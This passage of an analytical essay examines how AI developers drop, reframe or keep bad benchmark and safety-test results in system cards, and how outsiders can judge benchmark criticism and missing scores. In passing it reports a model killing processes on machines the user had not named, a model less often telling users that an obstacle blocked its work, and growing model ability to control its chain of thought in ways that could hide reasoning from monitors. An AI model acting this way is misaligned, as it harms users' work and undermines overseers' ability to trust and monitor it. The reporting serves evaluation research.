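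The explanation for Memory is specific and believable, because the monitor was arguably right in the cases that counted against it. But OpenAI also found that GPT-5.4 Thinking wrote much less reasoning than GPT-5 Thinking on these same two tests. Monitors generally do better with longer reasoning, so part of the decline could be real, and OpenAI said it couldn't fully rule out a problem with the model's reasoning in Memory. This became more plausible when GPT-6 Astra proved harder to monitor in September and OpenAI attributed most of the change to shorter, less informative reasoning.

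OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.5 card that it had also stopped using both tests internally, so its own staff lost the comparison too. It could have kept publishing the two scores with a warning. The text of the monitorability sections in the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra cards mentions neither test, although OpenAI added three new ones for GPT-5.6. Readers also can't tell from the current text of the GPT-5.4 card whether the announced plan dates from March, because OpenAI updated the relevant section on 24 April, the day after it released GPT-5.5.

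OpenAI sometimes attributes a worse result to the model rather than the test. GPT-5.5 did worse on two tests that use medical questions, and after a similar review OpenAI called both regressions genuine. In one test, GPT-5.5 was more likely to choose a diagnosis if the patient had proposed it, but it didn't visibly cite the patient's opinion as evidence. OpenAI kept this test, so readers can see that the result improved for GPT-5.6 Sol and worsened again for GPT-6 Astra.

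### Tests that stopped appearing

In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its new reasoning models made more factual errors than an older one. On PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, o3 gave false answers 33% of the time and o4-mini 48%, compared with 16% for o1. They also did worse on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, where the error rate was 51% for o3 and 79% for o4-mini, compared with 44% for o1. OpenAI said o3 tended to make more claims overall, so it made more correct claims as well as more false ones.

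OpenAI reported SimpleQA again for GPT-5 that August, despite the bad result. By 2026, it had dropped both SimpleQA and PersonQA from its sections on factual errors. The GPT-5.4 Thinking card has no such section among its baseline safety evaluations. For GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used conversations in which users had flagged an error by an earlier model, and for GPT-5.5 Instant it added two other sets of prompts. None of these cards includes a reason for leaving out the two tests, so they don't support a claim that OpenAI replaced them because of o3.

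The replacement resembles real use more closely but is worse at detecting regressions. As thezvi points out, a new model has a slight advantage on questions chosen because an older model got them wrong. GPT-5.5's results also depend on whether OpenAI counts errors by claim or by response. OpenAI reported that individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but that the share of responses with at least one error fell by only 3%, because GPT-5.5 made more claims per response.

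OpenAI also left out some measures of accidental damage. For GPT-5.5, it reported how often the model undid all its own changes to a workspace (52%) and how often it preserved the user's work while doing so (57%), both improvements on GPT-5.4 Thinking. The corresponding section for GPT-5.6 contains neither measure. Sol scored 83% at avoiding destructive actions, which OpenAI described as "slightly below" GPT-5.5's 88%. OpenAI added a stricter measure that also requires the model to finish the task, and the two models tied on it at 44%. This measure is useful because a model can avoid all damage by doing nothing. But the missing scores would have been particularly relevant for Sol because, in an example from the same card, it killed running processes on three virtual machines that the user had not named, and may have destroyed uncommitted work on one of them.

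Developers may remove a test even if their models haven't scored badly on it, and OpenAI sometimes explains removals that readers might otherwise miss. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI said it had removed two image tests, for illicit behaviour and attack planning, because its disallowed-content tests already measured those harms. It didn't say whether the disallowed-content tests include images, which matters because a model might refuse a written request but answer one that includes a picture.

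Google's record is harder to follow because it gives each result as a change from an earlier model, without the underlying scores. In 2025 it disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Flash had done worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash on automated safety tests, by 4.1% for text prompts and 9.6% for prompts with images. It attributed part of the decline to false positives, but acknowledged that the model sometimes produced forbidden content when users asked for it. Google kept both categories in its model card for Gemini 3 Pro that November, so there is no sign that it retired them. But that card compared Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it doesn't show whether the problem in Flash went away.

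### Changing what has to be tested

A developer can also change the policy that makes a test necessary. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the dangerous capabilities OpenAI tracks and the safeguards they require. In April 2025, two months after rating GPT-4.5 a medium risk for persuasion, OpenAI removed that category from the framework. It said it would deal with the risk through its rules on how models behave and how customers may use them. In 2026, OpenAI assessed GPT-5.5 in three main categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

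This differs from retiring a benchmark because OpenAI decided that the framework was the wrong place to manage persuasion risk, so it didn't need to show that its tests were saturated or flawed. There is a reasonable case for that decision, since political manipulation depends heavily on who uses a model and how. But a more persuasive model no longer triggers safeguards under the framework, and OpenAI has less reason to publish comparable scores. A medium rating did not block a release under the old rules, so GPT-4.5's result is only weak evidence that OpenAI made the change to escape a limit.

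Anthropic has reworded the threshold at which it considers a model able to help create novel chemical or biological weapons, and calls the change a clarification. If the same test results would put a model over the old threshold but not the new one, Anthropic has relaxed its standard rather than clarified it, even if every test remains in the system card. Anthropic could settle this by applying both wordings to its recent models and publishing the conclusions.

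### Declines that stayed in view

Developers often publish bad safety results, sometimes prominently. Anthropic mentioned Claude Opus 4.8's weaker resistance to prompt injection in the executive summary of the model's system card. VentureBeat quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.3 Instant had regressed on sexual content compared with both of its predecessors, and on self-harm compared with GPT-5.2 Instant.

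OpenAI also published declines on its new jailbreak test, but described the results for GPT-5.5 Instant, including the regression, as "directional rather than definitive" because it was still revising the test. This caveat would be more persuasive if OpenAI also applied it to good results. In March, it had reported an improvement for GPT-5.4 Thinking on the multi-turn test without a similar caveat. Still, it kept publishing results from the test, and GPT-6 Astra later scored better on it.

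Where a developer reports a bad result can matter as much as whether it reports it. OpenAI disclosed at the start of the GPT-5.6 card that the new models were more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user wanted, but it did so in the last sentence of a paragraph that opens with cybersecurity. By contrast, for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI made the decline in monitorability one of seven main points and gave it a bold heading.

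The Astra card also has the starkest numbers, which come from OpenAI's test of how often a model can follow instructions about its own chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words. A high score is worrying because a model with this ability might be able to hide its reasoning from a monitor. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. OpenAI changed the reasoning length it reported from card to card, but each time it gave the older models' scores at the new length, so readers could still see the trend.

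OpenAI continued to report unfavourable results in November, when it introduced GPT-6.2 Astra. In two tests, the new model was less likely than GPT-6 Astra to tell the user when an obstacle, such as a missing file, had blocked its work. OpenAI said that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions.

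## How to tell a valid criticism from selective reporting

Readers need to judge the quality of the test separately from the conduct of the developer. A developer can be right about a test's flaws but raise them at a suspiciously convenient time, as OpenAI did with SWE-Bench Pro, or criticize a test on weak grounds while still publishing its model's bad score, as Anthropic did with MRCR.

### Published grounds for retiring a test

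San Joaquin and colleagues list seven reasons to stop relying on a benchmark. They distinguish full deprecation, which means no longer using the benchmark, from partial deprecation, which means repairing it or removing the bad part.

| Ground | What has gone wrong | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Leading models score near the maximum | Not specified |
| Contamination | Models have memorised test material | Often partial: remove leaked tasks or vary the questions |
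| Statistical bias | One answer is so common that a model can score well by always giving it | Often partial: rebalance the tasks |
| Annotation errors | Labels or answer keys are wrong | Partial if the errors are few and fixable; full if they affect a large share |
| Task obsolescence | The skill no longer matters, or models have effectively mastered it | Usually full |
| Invalidated assumptions | The test depends on a simplification that no longer holds | Usually full |
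| Semantic drift | The meaning of the tasks or labels has changed over time | Not specified |

San Joaquin and colleagues deliberately set no thresholds and compare their list to case law. The list helps identify what kind of objection a developer is making, but it can't determine whether the objection is strong enough. Cherny's complaint that people don't use long contexts the way MRCR does is a claim about invalidated assumptions. If he is right, Anthropic had grounds to drop the whole test. OpenAI's complaints about SWE-bench Verified come closest to annotation errors and contamination, for which San Joaquin and colleagues often favour repair. OpenAI could have published a version without the 82 tasks it found flawed. The contamination would have been harder to fix, because the solutions to all 500 tasks are public.

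*Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes how the maintainers of Terminal-Bench repaired it. An AI-assisted audit collected evidence about each suspect task, including users' complaints and records of earlier attempts, and proposed fixes. One requirement was that a known correct solution should run reliably within the test's limits. The maintainers reviewed the proposals and released the accepted repairs as Terminal-Bench 2.1. Because the version number changed, readers can tell that they should not compare new scores with old ones.

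### The evidence each kind of objection needs

If a developer says that a test measures the wrong thing, it should show what the models got wrong. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), for which 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences, recommends this kind of error analysis. The test is probably valid if most failures come from a lack of the intended ability, but it needs work if they come from something else, such as an awkward answer format. For MRCR, Anthropic could have reported how often Opus 4.7 reproduced the wrong poem, garbled the right one or refused the request.

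Many tests have never been proved valid, so pointing this out about one of them isn't enough to justify retiring it. Only 53.4% of the papers in the review offered evidence of validity, and 31.2% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

A claim of contamination should show how much memorization raises the score. *CleanScore* (2026) proposes rewriting each public question in several ways that require the same reasoning, then comparing scores on the old and new wordings. Suppose a model scores 80% on the original questions and 70% on the rewritten ones. Some of that gap may exist because the rewritten questions are harder to understand. To measure this effect, the method repeats the comparison with questions that have never been public. If the model scores 60% on the originals and 56% on the rewrites, rewriting accounts for about 4 points of the 10-point gap, and familiarity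 with the original wording for the other 6. OpenAI's evidence that models could recite some SWE-bench solutions did not include a comparison like this.

The best evidence that a task is broken is a specific contradiction that anyone can confirm. A LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, gives an example from the Flipt project. The tests cover an operator that should return true when a value is not in a list. The tests predate a bug fix by Flipt's programmers, so they require the wrong answer and fail a correct solution.

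A computer can sometimes check a proof that a benchmark task is faulty. *Vero* (2026) introduces a test in which AI agents write software and prove that it meets a formal specification. An agent can also prove that the task is faulty by showing that the reference solution violates the specification, that one of the requirements is impossible to meet, or that some requirements conflict even though each can be met alone.

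Audits can have faults too. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) describes errors the researchers found in their own audit of five safety benchmarks on two small models. They edited questions to see whether irrelevant changes affected the scores, but for two of the benchmarks one kind of edit never reached the text the models saw, so the scores would have looked perfectly stable. In another case, their software could read only 44% of one model's answers and marked the rest wrong. A later repair introduced a bug that set some of the measured effects to exactly zero. None of these errors would have been visible in the published numbers, so outsiders need the underlying results as well as the auditor's conclusion.

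### Questions about the test

These standards suggest three questions about the test itself.

One test is whether the developer has published task-level evidence that others can check. A percentage such as "30% broken" isn't enough, because without a list of the tasks judged broken, readers can't check those judgments or recalculate scores.

A benchmark's flaws explain a newer model's lower score if the decline disappears when the developer removes the flawed tasks and rescores both models. If the decline remains, the model got worse even though the test was flawed. This is quite possible, because broken tasks that neither model passes lower both scores equally. On a 100-task test with 20 such tasks, removing them would turn a 9-point decline into one of about 11 points.

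Wang and colleagues recalculated the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard in this way. With the same agent software, Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 75.6%, 1.2 points below Opus 4.5. Removing the tasks with major faults reduced the gap to 0.7 points, and removing all flagged tasks reduced it to 0.3 points. I think this case is weak evidence, because the original gap was only six tasks and the leaderboard specifies high reasoning only for Opus 4.5. But it shows that outsiders can do the calculation when they have results for each task.

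The choice of tasks to remove must not depend on which ones the new model failed, or rescoring will almost always raise that model's score. Wang and colleagues' auditor could see the agents' attempts, so they checked whether it was flagging only tasks the agents had failed, and found that it had also flagged a fair number the agents had passed.

Undeserved passes need correcting too. *TestJack* (2026) describes an automated audit that rejected enough passing solutions to lower the pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro from 51.4% to 36.4%.

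Developers already recalculate some benchmark scores without suspect problems when a new model has improved. Anthropic said that Opus 4.7's lead over Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench held after it excluded problems the models might have memorised, according to a footnote quoted in Natural 20's *So Anthropic just launched Opus 4.7*. A developer can do the same calculation when a new model scores lower than its predecessor.

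An objection to a benchmark is more credible when people with no stake in the result, or with the opposite stake, agree with it. Anthropic's disclosure is valuable support for OpenAI's concerns about contamination because Anthropic had high scores on the same tests to protect. Epoch AI, which doesn't compete with OpenAI in selling models, now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

METR, an independent evaluator, has also found evidence of lenient grading. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), it asked four maintainers from three of the projects in Verified to review AI-written changes that had passed the automatic grader. The maintainers would have rejected many of them. Their standard is stricter than correctness, since a maintainer may reject working code because it is badly written.

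### Questions about the developer

The next questions are about consistency. A developer can fail them even if its criticism is correct.

One test is whether the developer objected to the benchmark before its model did badly on it, since an earlier objection can't be a reaction to the score. OpenAI's history with SWE-bench is mixed. When it created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, it rejected 68.3% of the original tasks it reviewed, so it had raised this kind of problem long before it fell behind. But it announced Verified's remaining faults only after Anthropic had taken a narrow lead.

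Readers can check whether the objection also applies to the replacement. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* appeared the day after OpenAI recommended Pro. Its author had audited 100 randomly chosen tasks with Claude's help and found many whose tests barely checked the required feature. A commenter who later audited the full set estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI retracted its recommendation more than four months after the post.

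DeepSWE, which OpenAI reported alongside Pro in July, may have a similar problem. *TestJack* rejected 43.5% of the solutions that passed it, but DeepSWE's creators had reported error rates of about 1% or less. The two measures may not be directly comparable, but the gap is so large that the auditors probably disagree about what counts as a correct solution.

One test is whether the developer applies the objection to its own earlier successes. San Joaquin and colleagues want any notice that retires a benchmark to explain how to interpret past results. OpenAI did reasonably well on this test by using its own GPT-5.2 as an example of a model that had memorized solutions. Cherny's replies about MRCR don't mention that Anthropic had used the benchmark two months earlier to claim a lead.

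Did the developer publish the last score it obtained before retiring the benchmark? If it did, others can investigate the other questions. Bean and colleagues similarly advise people who revise a benchmark to report results on the original as well. A developer that has already run the test can publish the score with almost no extra work.

### Auditing only the bad results

A developer can answer most of these questions well for every test it retires and still publish a biased record, if it looks for flaws only in the tests on which its models did badly.

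Suppose a developer runs ten tests on a new model and its predecessor. Each test has 100 tasks, including 20 broken ones that neither model can solve. The new model gains 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 points on seven tests and loses 4, 6 and 9 on the other three, so the average change is zero. The developer audits only the three tests with losses, correctly reports that a fifth of their tasks are broken, and retires them. The average gain on the remaining seven is 2.7 points.

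Every statement in those three audits is true, but the flaws they describe can't explain the losses, because the tests on which the new model improved have just as many. If the developer had removed the broken tasks from all ten tests, the average change would still have been zero. It could also have audited a few randomly chosen tests on which the model improved and found that they were just as flawed.

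A company that wants a reason to drop a typical benchmark can probably find a real fault in it. Wang and colleagues found major faults in 14.1% of the coding tasks they examined and 42.2% of the safety tasks. The rate for individual safety benchmarks ranged from 3% to more than 90% on some of the larger ones. San Joaquin and colleagues worry that developers have little incentive to retire flawed tests that make their models look good.

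Comparing tests fairly requires the same auditor and the same standard, because estimates for a single test can differ widely.

| Audit | What the auditors examined | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tasks that o3 often failed (Verified); tasks that a filter flagged (Pro) | 16.4% of all tasks flawed | About 30% of all tasks flawed |
| Wang and colleagues | Every task, with one rubric | 4.2% of tasks with major faults | 11.6% of tasks with major faults |
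| *TestJack* | Solutions that had passed | 7.6% rejected | 29.2% rejected |

Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10% for Verified. OpenAI's figure is nearly four times Wang and colleagues', even though OpenAI examined only 138 of the 500 tasks. Yet all three audits found a higher fault rate in Pro than in Verified. So OpenAI had recommended moving to a test with more broken tasks, although it had some evidence that models had memorised less of it.

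Wang and colleagues applied the same rubric to GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional work, and found major faults in 80 of its 220 tasks (36%). In February, OpenAI had presented GDPval as an example of better test design because experts write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the answers. Neither of its two posts about SWE-bench includes an audit of GDPval. The 36% may be too high, since the rubric penalises instructions that leave the expected result open, and a human grader can allow for that. Reviewers checked 56 of the major faults reported across 12 benchmarks and fully agreed with 73% of those they checked. Still, the figure is high enough that OpenAI should examine GDPval as closely as it examined SWE-bench Pro.

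*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for selective reporting across the industry by comparing estimates of models' abilities from benchmarks that leading developers had reported with estimates from other benchmarks. It found no statistically significant evidence that developers were optimising for tests or reporting them strategically. This is mildly reassuring, but the method is poorly suited to detecting whether developers drop benchmarks after bad results. It counts a benchmark as reported if a leading developer has ever published a score on it, so a dropped benchmark would still be in the reported group.

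### Four cases compared

The table applies the questions to MRCR, the two SWE-bench tests and one safety test, Memory, which is one of the two monitoring tests OpenAI dropped. A newer model did worse than an earlier one on MRCR and Memory, whereas OpenAI was only trailing a competitor on the SWE-bench tests.

| Question | MRCR | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer object before the bad result? | Not publicly | No, though it had criticised the original SWE-bench | No, but outsiders had | No |
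| Can others check task-level evidence? | Anthropic gave none; the tasks are public | Partly: examples but no full list | Partly: examples but no full list | No |
| Does the objection apply to the replacement? | Partly | Yes | OpenAI recommended none | Unknown |
| Does it apply to scores the developer had advertised? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Does rescoring remove the decline or deficit? | Not applicable: the objection is to the whole test | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
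| Do others agree? | A few users, in part | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Did the developer publish the last score? | Yes for Opus 4.7; not for Mythos Preview | Yes for GPT-5.2; later models unknown | Yes, including GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes for GPT-5.4 Thinking |

These questions don't matter equally, so the cases shouldn't be ranked by counting favourable answers. Good task-level evidence can establish that a test is flawed even if the developer raised the problem at a suspicious moment. For Pro, the evidence against the test is strong, and the main complaint about OpenAI is that it recommended the test before auditing it. For Verified, the flaws are also real, but OpenAI applied a stricter standard to the old test than to the new one.

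Anthropic was open about Opus 4.7's MRCR score but hasn't shown that the test is bad. Outsiders can credit OpenAI for disclosing the decline on Memory without accepting its view that the test caused much of the drop.

### When the questions mislead

Honest objections to a benchmark will often come late, so the question about timing can be unfair to a developer that discovers a flaw only because its models have improved. *Vero* reports that errors in formal specifications can survive review by a benchmark's creators and come to light only when an agent attempts the proof. OpenAI similarly says that better models have made it much easier to inspect tests and failed attempts. Flaws also matter more as scores rise. A few impossible tasks hardly affect the result when a model solves 30% of the benchmark, but when it solves 80%, they may make up much of what it still fails.

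Impossible tasks in a benchmark can explain why scores stopped rising, but not why a new model fails tasks that its predecessor solved. If a developer says that only its recent models are good enough to find a benchmark's flaws, readers can check whether it has also used them to audit benchmarks on which they did well.

When a test is private, a developer may have good evidence for its criticism but be unable to release it, because publishing the tasks would let future models train on them and some safety tests contain dangerous material. The developer could instead let an outside reviewer inspect a random sample of the tasks under a confidentiality agreement and publish the reviewer's conclusions.

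Audits that agree may also be less independent than they look. Wang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7, and *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* also relied on Claude. If Claude misunderstands a certain kind of task, both audits may contain the same mistake. This is partly why the human reviews by OpenAI's engineers and METR's maintainers are valuable, even though they covered fewer tasks.

Finally, a developer could prepare an excuse by attaching a vague warning to every test. Such a warning should count for little, even though it would predate any bad result. An objection is useful if the developer explains before the scores are known what the fault is and which results it would make unreliable.

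## What outsiders can infer from a missing score

Sometimes a developer publishes a test score for one model and leaves it out for the next without giving a reason, as OpenAI did with its function-calling test when it released GPT-5.5. Economists have studied this kind of omission since the early 1980s, mostly in firms deciding what to tell buyers and investors.

### When silence protects a developer

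*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) independently showed that a seller may gain nothing by hiding bad news. The argument assumes that the seller knows how good its product is, that buyers know that it knows, that disclosure is free, and that buyers can verify what the seller discloses.

Suppose the change in a benchmark score from an old model to a new one is equally likely to be anything from −10 to +10 points. If no developer published its change, readers would guess an average of zero, so any developer with a gain would benefit from publishing. Once those developers publish, only declines remain hidden, and readers lower their guess for a silent developer to −5. A developer with a 3-point decline now benefits from publishing too. The guess falls to −7.5, then to −8.75, and so on,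 in a process economists call unravelling, until only a developer with the full 10-point decline has nothing to gain from publishing.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers keep quiet about facts that would move their firm's share price. His explanation was that investors can't tell whether a manager has any information to disclose. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* describes how sellers with bad enough news can then "pool" with sellers who know nothing.

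A developer can partly hide a poor score if it might never have run the test and readers can't check. Readers then assume that its model changed by the average for all developers that published no score, including those that never ran the test. A developer that has a score publishes it only if its model did better than that average.

| Chance that the developer has no score | Declines it hides | Share of existing scores it hides |
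|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 0% |
| 1% | More than 8.2 points | 9% |
| 10% | More than 5.2 points | 24% |
| 50% | More than 1.7 points | 41% |

Even a 1% chance that no score exists lets developers hide the worst declines. But readers would assume that a silent developer's model had dropped by 8.2 points, so silence would still hurt the developer.

A developer that published a score on a test last time and could cheaply run it again is close to the top of this table. It already has the tasks and the software, and a 200-page system card has room for another row. Readers have good reason to suspect that it has a score or chose not to get one. Dye's explanation fits better when the test is expensive, when the developer has never published a score on it, or when the developer has credibly said that it no longer runs the test. OpenAI said this about its Memory and Anti-Scheming tests, so readers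 can't infer from the missing scores how later models would do on them.

A developer may also withhold a score because it doesn't know what its audience wants, as the title of CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) suggests. A high score on a hacking test could please customers but alarm regulators, so a developer might not publish it even if it shows a clear improvement.

Real readers are probably less suspicious than these theories assume. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had volunteers play a simple game in which one player could choose whether to share private information with another. The informed players shared favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many of the others were not sceptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of system cards rarely get such feedback, because they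 seldom learn what a missing score was. A developer may therefore gain by omitting a poor score, even when careful readers would infer that it was poor.

Developers often leave out good scores too, so a missing score can have an innocent explanation that neither theory covers. The missing MMLU scores of recent leading models are a likely example. Agarwal and Jain describe missing scores like these as "often a deliberate reporting choice, not evidence of poor performance".

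### How much a missing score should change a reader's mind

Outsiders can use Bayes' rule to estimate how likely a missing score is to be a regression. Suppose a developer published results on 100 tests for its previous model, and its new model does worse on 20 of them. If the developer omits 60% of the regressions and, for harmless reasons, 10% of the other 80 results, it leaves out 12 regressions and 8 other scores. In this example, a missing score raises the chance of a regression from 20% to 60%.

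Now suppose the developer omits 30% of the other results instead of 10%. It then leaves out 24 harmless scores along with the same 12 regressions, so the chance that a missing score is a regression is only 12 in 36, or 33%. An outsider can therefore infer much less from a missing score, even though the developer is hiding just as many bad results.

| Share of other results that the developer omits | Chance that a missing score is a regression |
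|---|---|
| 2% | 88% |
| 10% | 60% |
| 30% | 33% |
| 60% | 20% |

In the last row, the developer omits regressions and other results equally often, so a missing score reveals nothing.

These percentages are only illustrations, because nobody has measured how often developers omit regressions. Even without that rate, readers can set an upper limit on the chance that a missing score is a regression. The limit is the share of tests on which the model regressed, divided by the share of tests with missing scores, and it assumes the developer omits every regression. If a model regresses on 20% of tests and 36% of its scores are missing, the chance is at most 20/36, or 56%. If 60% of the scores are missing, the limit is 33%. Outsiders can count missing scores, so they mainly need a reasonable estimate of how often new models regress.

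The assumed rate of harmless omissions should also vary by test. If the previous model scored 99%, a developer might well drop the test because it is no longer interesting, so a rate of 50% seems plausible. A missing score would then mean a 23% chance of a regression, barely higher than before. If the previous model scored 60% and the developer had put the result in its headline table, harmless omissions should be rare. At a rate of 5%, a missing score would mean a 75% chance of a regression.

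### Estimating the rate of harmless omissions

To estimate these rates, someone could build a table from a developer's past system cards, with a row for each model and a column for each test. Every case in which the developer published a test for one model and then released a successor counts as one observation. The researcher records whether the successor's score is missing, and then looks for outside measurements of both models to see whether the successor had regressed. The result might look like this invented example:

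| Outside evidence | Cases | Successor's score missing | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor regressed | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Successor did not regress | 160 | 16 | 10% |
| Nobody has tested both models | 300 | 54 | 18% |

Of the 200 scores with outside evidence, 40 were regressions, and developers omitted 20 of those (50%). They also omitted 16 of the other 160, a harmless omission rate of 10%, so 20 of the 36 missing scores, or 56%, were regressions. These estimates are still rough. With only 40 regressions, the 95% interval for the 50% figure runs from about 35% to 65%.

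The bottom row shows that developers omitted 18% of scores both in the cases that outsiders had tested and in those they hadn't. If the two figures were far apart, the tested cases would be a poor guide to the rest. The researcher should include every test in every card over a fixed period, rather than build the sample from controversial cases such as MRCR, which people noticed because of the bad score.

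A missing score is relevant only if the developer reported that benchmark for an earlier model. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected public scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks, which filled only 7.6% of the table. Even after it merged near-duplicates and removed models and benchmarks with few scores, 76.7% of the remaining table (84 models and 133 benchmarks) was blank. Most of these blanks are irrelevant because the developer had never reported the benchmark before. The table is a good starting point for finding the relevant ones, since it gives a source for each score, but a researcher would first have to separate out the scores that didn't come from the model's developer, which are about half of the total.

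Developers change the benchmarks in their launch announcements so often that harmless omissions must be common. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 38.5% appeared in only one release, and 63.2% were used by only one developer. The most popular, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the releases analysed. These figures somewhat exaggerate the turnover, because a benchmark that first appeared in December had little time to appear again. The study also excluded system cards, where omissions are probably rarer and therefore more informative.

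The same study suggests that developers don't readily drop a test just because someone has found errors in it. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of that year's mentions of the test in release announcements came after the report. This may be partly because developers released more models late in the year. Still, if developers keep using tests with known faults, faults may not be the reason for an unexplained omission.

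Developers also disclose less about some social impacts than they used to. Reuel and colleagues rated the detail of developers' reports from 0 to 3. The average for environmental costs dropped from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later, though only four models came out in the earlier quarter and 11 in the later one. Meta reported on bias in detail for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but only vaguely for its most recent release. Reuel and colleagues conclude that companies can report environmental costs when they want to. A missing benchmark score is suspicious for the same reason if the developer has published results on that benchmark before.

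None of these studies compares missing scores with published ones to see whether the missing ones were worse. The table by Zeng and Papailiopoulos could make this possible. They found that two underlying numbers per model explain most of the differences in benchmark scores, and used those numbers to predict scores they had hidden from their program. The median error was 4.6 points. If errors are roughly normal, that implies a standard deviation of about 7 points, so a single prediction is far too imprecise to show that a developer hid a 3-point decline on one test. But if outsiders measured 100 missing scores and the errors were mostly independent, the average difference from the predictions would have a standard error of only about 0.7 points, small enough to detect an average shortfall of 2 points. They should make the same comparison for published scores, in case the predictions are too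 high in general.

### Recovering the number

Outsiders can get better evidence by finding the missing score. The most reliable way is to run the old test on both models under the same settings, rather than compare a new result with the developer's old figure.

Independent evaluators sometimes have the score already. When Epoch AI compared developers' GPQA scores with its own results, it found that Mistral had not published a score for Mistral Large, so it used one from another evaluator, which Mistral had endorsed. The standard error of Epoch AI's scores on this test is around 2 to 3 points. If the errors for two models are independent, the difference between their scores must be about 6 to 8 points to be clearly more than noise. Comparing the models question by question would detect smaller differences.

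Anyone using an independent evaluator's scores has to check which version of the test produced them. Epoch AI upgraded its software, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, and scores rose significantly. It changed the version number to 2.0.0, retested key models and removed the older results from its default graph. Someone who compared a new model's post-upgrade score with its predecessor's pre-upgrade score could easily miss a regression. Readers can avoid this mistake by checking Epoch AI's dated changelog.

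The number of tasks can differ too. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 don't work reliably on its systems. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. Leaving out 16 tasks could change a score by at most 3.2 points, but Epoch AI expects a far smaller effect. On another leaderboard, leaving them out would change GPT-5 Mini's score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

A rival's announcement may also contain the missing score, since developers often print competitors' results beside their own. These scores need care because the rival wants its own model to look good. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that companies have sometimes compared their models with outdated scores from competitors.

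Most scores have no second measurement. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined about 102,000 published results from 30 organisations. Of 49,865 pairings of a model with a benchmark, 98.2% had scores from only one party. When several parties had reported a score, 7.2% of the pairings differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Among the 181 groups of results that came from more than one organisation, 51.9% did. Either way, a gap of a few points between a developer's score and an outsider's is weak evidence of anything. The database also has a field for recording that a benchmark is out of date or that a newer version has replaced it, but no one had filled it in for any of the 635 benchmarks, so researchers have to reconstruct retirements from the documents themselves.

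Outsiders can find missing scores by comparing old and new system cards row by row, looking for missing tests, blank cells, new names and changes in the number of tasks. It helps to save a copy of each card on the day it comes out, because developers edit them later, as OpenAI did with its GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 cards. Readers can then see exactly what the developer removed, whereas a changelog may show only that the card changed.

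The scores of older models are especially useful in this comparison. If an old model's score differs between an earlier card and a new one, the test, the settings or the model itself has changed, and the two cards' figures are no longer comparable. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.6 card that readers should generally not compare its disallowed-content results with scores outside the table, because policies, graders and datasets change. So a reader can't safely fill a blank in that table with a number from an earlier card.

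Sometimes a developer changes the scoring rule but publishes enough detail for readers to undo the change. On HealthBench, OpenAI subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters by which the average answer exceeds 2,000 characters. Before this adjustment, GPT-5.1 scored 64.2 and GPT-5 scored 63.1. GPT-5.1's answers averaged 4,222 characters, so it loses 13.3 points, while GPT-5 loses only 5.4. After the adjustment, GPT-5.1 scores 50.9, a regression from GPT-5's 57.7. OpenAI published the formula and the average lengths, so anyone can calculate the score under either rule.

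If nobody can run the test, predicting the score from the model's other results is a poor substitute. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried their prediction method on 27 models, using only data from before each model's release. With five known scores for the new model, the typical error was 4.83 points, and with ten it was 2.57. When two models differed by at least five points, the method ranked them correctly 92.1% of the time. But it relies on the fact that a model that is good at one thing is usually good at others, so it is likely to miss a narrow regression. Opus 4.7 improved on many tests while its MRCR score fell sharply, and a prediction from those other tests would probably have been far too high.

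### Models that outsiders can't test

To rerun a benchmark, outsiders need access to both the old and new models. Developers withdraw old models and sometimes update a model without changing its name, so an outsider who tests GPT-5.5 today may not be testing the version OpenAI launched. Outsiders also can't run private tests unless the developer cooperates.

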